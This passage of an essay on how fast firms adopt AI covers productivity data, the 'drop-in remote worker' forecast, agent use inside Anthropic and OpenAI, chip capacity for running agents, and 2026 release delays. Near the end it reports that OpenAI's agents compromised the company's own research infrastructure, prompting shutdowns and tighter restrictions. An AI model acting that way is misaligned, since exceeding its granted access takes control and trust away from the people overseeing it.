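Furman also shows why strong economic growth is weak evidence of adoption. Data centre construction and the stock market boom would have raised US output even if nobody had used the data centres for anything useful. Building and equipping them had raised output by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, according to a simulation with the Federal Reserve's economic model. The effect was small because the country imports most of the equipment. Adding the stock market boom, which encourages people to spend,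 brought the effect to 0.6%.

Company accounts also show little sign of a gain. *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026) cites data from Apollo's Torsten Slok showing flat revenue per worker and profit margins at S&P 500 companies, excluding the seven largest technology firms. Those figures also reflect wages, prices and demand, and the J-curve described earlier makes weak early numbers hard to interpret.

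Controlled studies of single tasks have found much larger effects. The Productivity Institute cites customer support staff who resolved 14% more queries an hour with an AI assistant, and professionals who finished writing and analysis tasks 40% faster. These gains are smaller in a company's accounts partly because people use AI for only a small part of the week. In Gallup's November survey, which Kemp (2026) describes in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort.

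Another reason is that a faster task leaves the tasks around it as slow as before. According to the Productivity Institute, AI tools more than triple the amount of code that developers write, but the amount of software they release rises by only 30%, because checking, testing and launching still depend on people. If writing code takes up a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes it three times as fast, the number of releases is multiplied by

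1 / (1 − s + s/3)

This equals 1.3 when s is about 35%. If that share is right, even a tool that wrote code instantly would let the same team release only about 53% more software, unless AI also sped up checking, testing and launching.

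## Whether AI can shorten its own adoption

So far, people have had to learn AI tools, connect them to other software and check their output. Some forecasters expect later systems to do much of this themselves. An AI system that works like an employee might also help to redesign an accounts department, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. If so, the decades that firms took to adopt electricity and computers are a poor guide to how long they will take to adopt AI.

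### The drop-in remote worker

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, predicted that three fairly obvious improvements would take AI "from a tool to something that looks more like drop-in remote worker replacements". The improvements were a context long enough to brief the model on a whole job, more computation for thinking, and full use of a computer.

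A system like this would start work at the building supplies firm much as a new employee does, by getting a login, reading last year's emails and opening the accounting software. Nobody would have to write code to connect it to the ledger, so most of the setup cost that makes automation unprofitable for small firms would disappear. Aschenbrenner also thought adoption could be abrupt, because adapting a company to weaker models takes a lot of work, and many firms might still be doing that work when the drop-in worker makes it unnecessary.

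A developer can also copy a trained model, whereas every new clerk needs months to learn the job. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it. The chips that trained a model on D tokens in T seconds can therefore generate up to

3 × D / T tokens per second

If a training run used 10 trillion tokens and lasted 100 days, the same cluster could then generate about 3.5 million tokens per second. The developer could run 100,000 copies at 35 tokens per second each as soon as training ended. The real number would be lower, because running a model puts more strain on a chip's memory than training it does. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, who expected the clusters of about 2027 to run "millions of instances".

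In the 2023 dialogue that Habryka moderated, Kokotajlo argued that AI companies would use AI engineers "much sooner than the general economy" because they can use a model internally without first turning it into a product consumers will buy. He added that by the time a model can work as a remote engineer, it can also do most of the tedious work of making itself useful. Cotra agreed that AI companies would come first but expected a ramp-up, in which early systems join existing workflows, improve themselves and change the workflows to make better use of themselves.

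Erdil was asked to assume that every technical problem had been solved and that perfect digital copies of a productive person existed. Erdil still expected a delay of a few years, perhaps a decade, because people wouldn't start using the copies immediately. This estimate is useful because it covers adoption alone. It is much shorter than the delays in the history of electricity, even though Erdil is the most sceptical of the three forecasters.

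### Programming as the fastest case

If AI can shorten its own adoption, the effect should appear first among programmers at AI companies. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026). *Anthropic admite* (iMasters, 2026) reports that the share was in single digits when the company launched Claude Code in February 2025.

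If the starting share was 5%, the rise took 15 months. On the S-shaped curve described earlier, a technology that takes 30 years to go from 1% to 50% would take about 28 years to go from 5% to 80%. Anthropic's programmers therefore adopted AI more than 20 times as fast as firms adopted electricity or computers.

The comparison favors AI because it sets one enthusiastic company, which makes the tool, against whole economies. AI's share of code is also different from its share of work, since someone still has to decide what the code should do. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

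OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the use of agents by the company's research staff. At the start of the year, the median staff member used agents modestly. By mid-August, the median was over $600 worth of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users were using over $7,000. Until June, agents worked fewer total hours than people did. In August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

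Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, read the values off OpenAI's chart. The median was about $150 a day in June, stayed near that level into July, then rose steeply to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model that later became GPT-6 Astra. If that is right, they changed how they worked within weeks once a good enough model existed, and much of the earlier delay was because models weren't yet good enough.

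Some evidence also supports Kokotajlo's claim that AI can do the tedious work of its own adoption. OpenAI's agents proved good at fixing problems with the company's research infrastructure. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions for researchers, and one team stopped holding them.

But heavy use hasn't removed the need for people. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also spent only a tiny fraction of their output on high-level planning. OpenAI considers its system a "research intern" and hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that models can't yet automate AI research, based on InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of that ability.

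In 2023 Kokotajlo guessed that his team at OpenAI could work about ten times faster with an AI remote engineer that thought at ten times human speed. Cotra thought that was too high for the first systems that seemed able to do an engineer's job. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI. Kokotajlo was right about who would adopt first, but three agent-days per human day have so far produced far less than a tenfold gain.

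Outside AI companies, programmers have also adopted AI faster than other workers. In mid-2025, about 47% of developers used AI daily, according to a survey cited in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Gallup found that 10% of all US employees did so that August. At the pace of the following year, other employees would reach 47% in about 2029, roughly four years after developers. The true gap may be smaller, because developers who answer such surveys probably like new tools more than most developers do.

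Revenue has grown quickly too. By October, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion and OpenAI's was $40 billion, according to Stewart. These totals include much revenue from uses other than programming. Together they equal about 0.5% of the $20 trillion that people earn each year from work they could do remotely.

### Why programmers moved first

Code is unusually easy to check. A programmer can run the tests in seconds, see which lines an agent changed and undo them. Programmers can also build any connection an agent lacks, without waiting for a software supplier. Most places don't require a licence to write code.

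AI companies also had their own reason to start with programming, since it speeds up their research. But the kind of work seems to matter too, even where management is keen on AI. OpenAI says its researchers' use of coding agents has grown faster than its other teams' use, though those teams have the same employer and an obvious interest in using its products.

Other occupations share some of these features:

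| Occupation | Quick ways to check the work | Workers build their own tools | Legal barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | tests, reversible changes | usually | few |
| Data analysts | some, but a wrong method can look right | often | few, apart from privacy |
| Customer support staff | some, such as whether a refund went through | rarely | few |
| Accounts clerks | good for invoices, poor for disputes | rarely | few |
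| Auditors | slow, and often a matter of judgement | rarely | a qualified person has to sign |
| Radiologists | slow, and sometimes only after months | rarely | licensing and device approval |

Data analysis looks most like programming, and much of it is programming. Workers in customer support and invoice processing don't build their own tools, but one supplier can build a tool for thousands of firms. A drop-in AI worker would make the lack of tool builders matter even less, since it could use the same screens as a person. It would speed adoption less in auditing and radiology, where the main barriers are legal responsibility and slow feedback.

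Price also matters. An accounts clerk on $40,000 a year costs about $160 a working day, so a firm wouldn't spend $600 a day on agents to help one clerk. OpenAI's researchers are worth far more to their employer. But David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, whose findings Stewart summarises, estimate that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, what cost $600 in August 2026 would cost about $46 a year later. On price alone, ordinary offices might be only a year or so behind AI companies.

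### How many agents the chips can run

Copying a model is free, but every copy needs chips to run on. The number of copies a chip can run depends heavily on how much text each copy keeps in its context. To produce each token, the chip must read the model's parameters and a saved record of that context from memory. All the copies on a machine can share the parameters, but each needs its own record.

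In its May estimate, Epoch AI used Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. The saved record is about 280 megabytes for a context of 8,500 tokens, which implies about 4 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens. Epoch AI then estimated what the world's stock of Nvidia's newest chips could produce at the end of 2025. Those chips made up roughly 40% of all AI computing capacity.

Epoch AI took 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed that users would accept. An agent can run for all 168 hours of the week, compared with 40 for a full-time employee, so

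full-time equivalents = (tokens per second / 35) × (168 / 40)

| Text supplied with each request | Output tokens per second | Agents running at once | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 2.4 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 720 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 60 million |

The middle row is closest to current coding agents. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test based on real coding sessions, in which requests averaged about 27,000 tokens and the longest reached about 131,000. A drop-in worker that remembers months of dealings with suppliers would probably be nearer the bottom row, unless it kept most of its memory in files. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and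 people 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Most of what the agents processed was text they had already seen, so token counts overstate how much work they do.

Full-time equivalents measure hours worked rather than how much work gets finished. An agent generating 35 tokens per second writes far faster than a person, but it may spend the night on a bad idea.

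In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI *Data Insights*, November 2026), Li estimates that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general. Li based the estimate on chip sales and an index of how well each chip runs models. If the same growth applied to the bottom row, 60 million full-time equivalents would become about 280 million within a year, nearly three times the estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The 280 million figure assumes that nobody uses the chips for training, research or chatbots. If agents got a fifth of the capacity, there would be about 55 million.

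Programming alone could use a lot of this. If each of the world's 30 million or so software engineers used agents as heavily as OpenAI's research staff did in August, they would need 93 million full-time equivalents. That is more than the whole bottom row and equal to about an eighth of the middle one.

Epoch AI's work leaves it unclear whether a shortage of chips or a shortage of customers will come first. In May, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply, and expected a shortage. Anthropic had already reduced customers' quotas at busy times. In a shortage, prices for the best models would rise, and programmers would probably outbid accounts departments. Ordinary users would move to smaller models, which have been quickly catching up with older large ones.

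By October, the worry was a glut of computing power. Li and Bye (2026) estimated in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips from 2025 to 2027 could run top models for as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees work. If a fifth of that computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. But even if AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

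The two findings are compatible if programming accounts for much of the recent growth in demand. Once most programmers use agents heavily, demand can keep growing that fast only if other occupations start to do the same. In that case, capacity would limit adoption for the next year or so, and the slower changes inside firms would limit it afterwards.

Li and Bye's figures also give a rough price for an agent. If the lower revenue estimate belongs with the lower number of agents,

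$2.6 trillion / (0.2 × 140 million) ≈ $93,000 per full-time equivalent per year

The agent costs more than twice the clerk's pay. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, it would cost less than the clerk in about four months. A chip shortage could delay this, but probably not by many years.

A shortage would affect AI companies least, because they decide who gets their chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027, a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of an AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. This assumes large efficiency gains, and a million copies may be less useful than they sound. Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that only a limited number of workers can share research, because some of it has to happen in order and someone has to put the pieces together. Standard models of technological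 growth leave this out, according to the July issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

### Limits that more copies don't remove

A firm can't expect 100 agents to finish its accounting work 100 times sooner, because suppliers still take days to reply, the auditor comes once a year, and someone has to answer for the payments. A drop-in worker makes answering for them harder in one respect, because it needs the same access as an employee. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. A cautious finance director would give an agent fewer permissions than a clerk, and deciding which ones is the kind of integration work that the drop-in worker was supposed to make unnecessary.

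An AI agent also doesn't remove people's reasons to resist it. A manager whose position depends on controlling certain data may take as long to give it to an agent as to a human analyst.

Competition could get around such resistance. New firms that rely on AI from the start could take customers from old ones and put them out of business, so the old firms would never have to reorganise. The effect depends on the share of costs that AI can cut. A building supplies firm with sales of $10 million would save only 0.4% of sales if a free AI agent replaced its $40,000 clerk, which isn't enough to win many customers. A bookkeeping company whose main cost is clerks could cut its prices substantially. So adoption may be much faster at firms that sell cognitive work than at firms that need some of it done. The building supplies firm might then automate its accounts by hiring the cheaper bookkeeping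 company.

New work also appears as AI takes over old tasks. OpenAI's researchers now run more experiments each, though they also have more computing power. Agents there do 3.1 days of work for every human day, or about 76% of the combined working time, but people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. A forecast that AI will do three quarters of the hours in an occupation can therefore come true while most people in it keep their jobs. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to become the main bottleneck.

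Extra work of this kind depends on demand. A research team always has another experiment to try, but the building supplies firm has a limited number of invoices. Once an agent handles them reliably, the clerk would need other work, such as negotiating better terms with suppliers.

### Delays on release in 2026

AI companies have faced delays even in using models internally. After discovering what its agents had done, OpenAI shut down part of its training system on 20 July and brought it back with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August, it further restricted where staff could run Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

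The following week, computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59%. But researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the drop. Restrictions on one model therefore delayed that model much more than they reduced OpenAI's overall research activity.

Governments have delayed releases too. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes a June executive order that called for voluntary government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July.

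In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The wait would apply to AI companies' own research, where adoption has been fastest, and would slow the growth of AI's abilities more directly than it would slow adoption by ordinary employers.

Delays of one to three months are short compared with the years firms take to reorganise. But if a new generation of models came out every six months and each was delayed by 90 days, progress that depends on one generation helping to build the next could take up to 50% longer.

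A sudden withdrawal is a different problem for an employer. If the building supplies firm had replaced its clerk with an agent that ran only on one of the withdrawn models, it would have had nobody to do its accounts for 19 days, including the end of June, when monthly payments were due. A firm that takes this risk seriously would keep someone who knows the work, or make sure the agent could also run on an older model or one from another developer.
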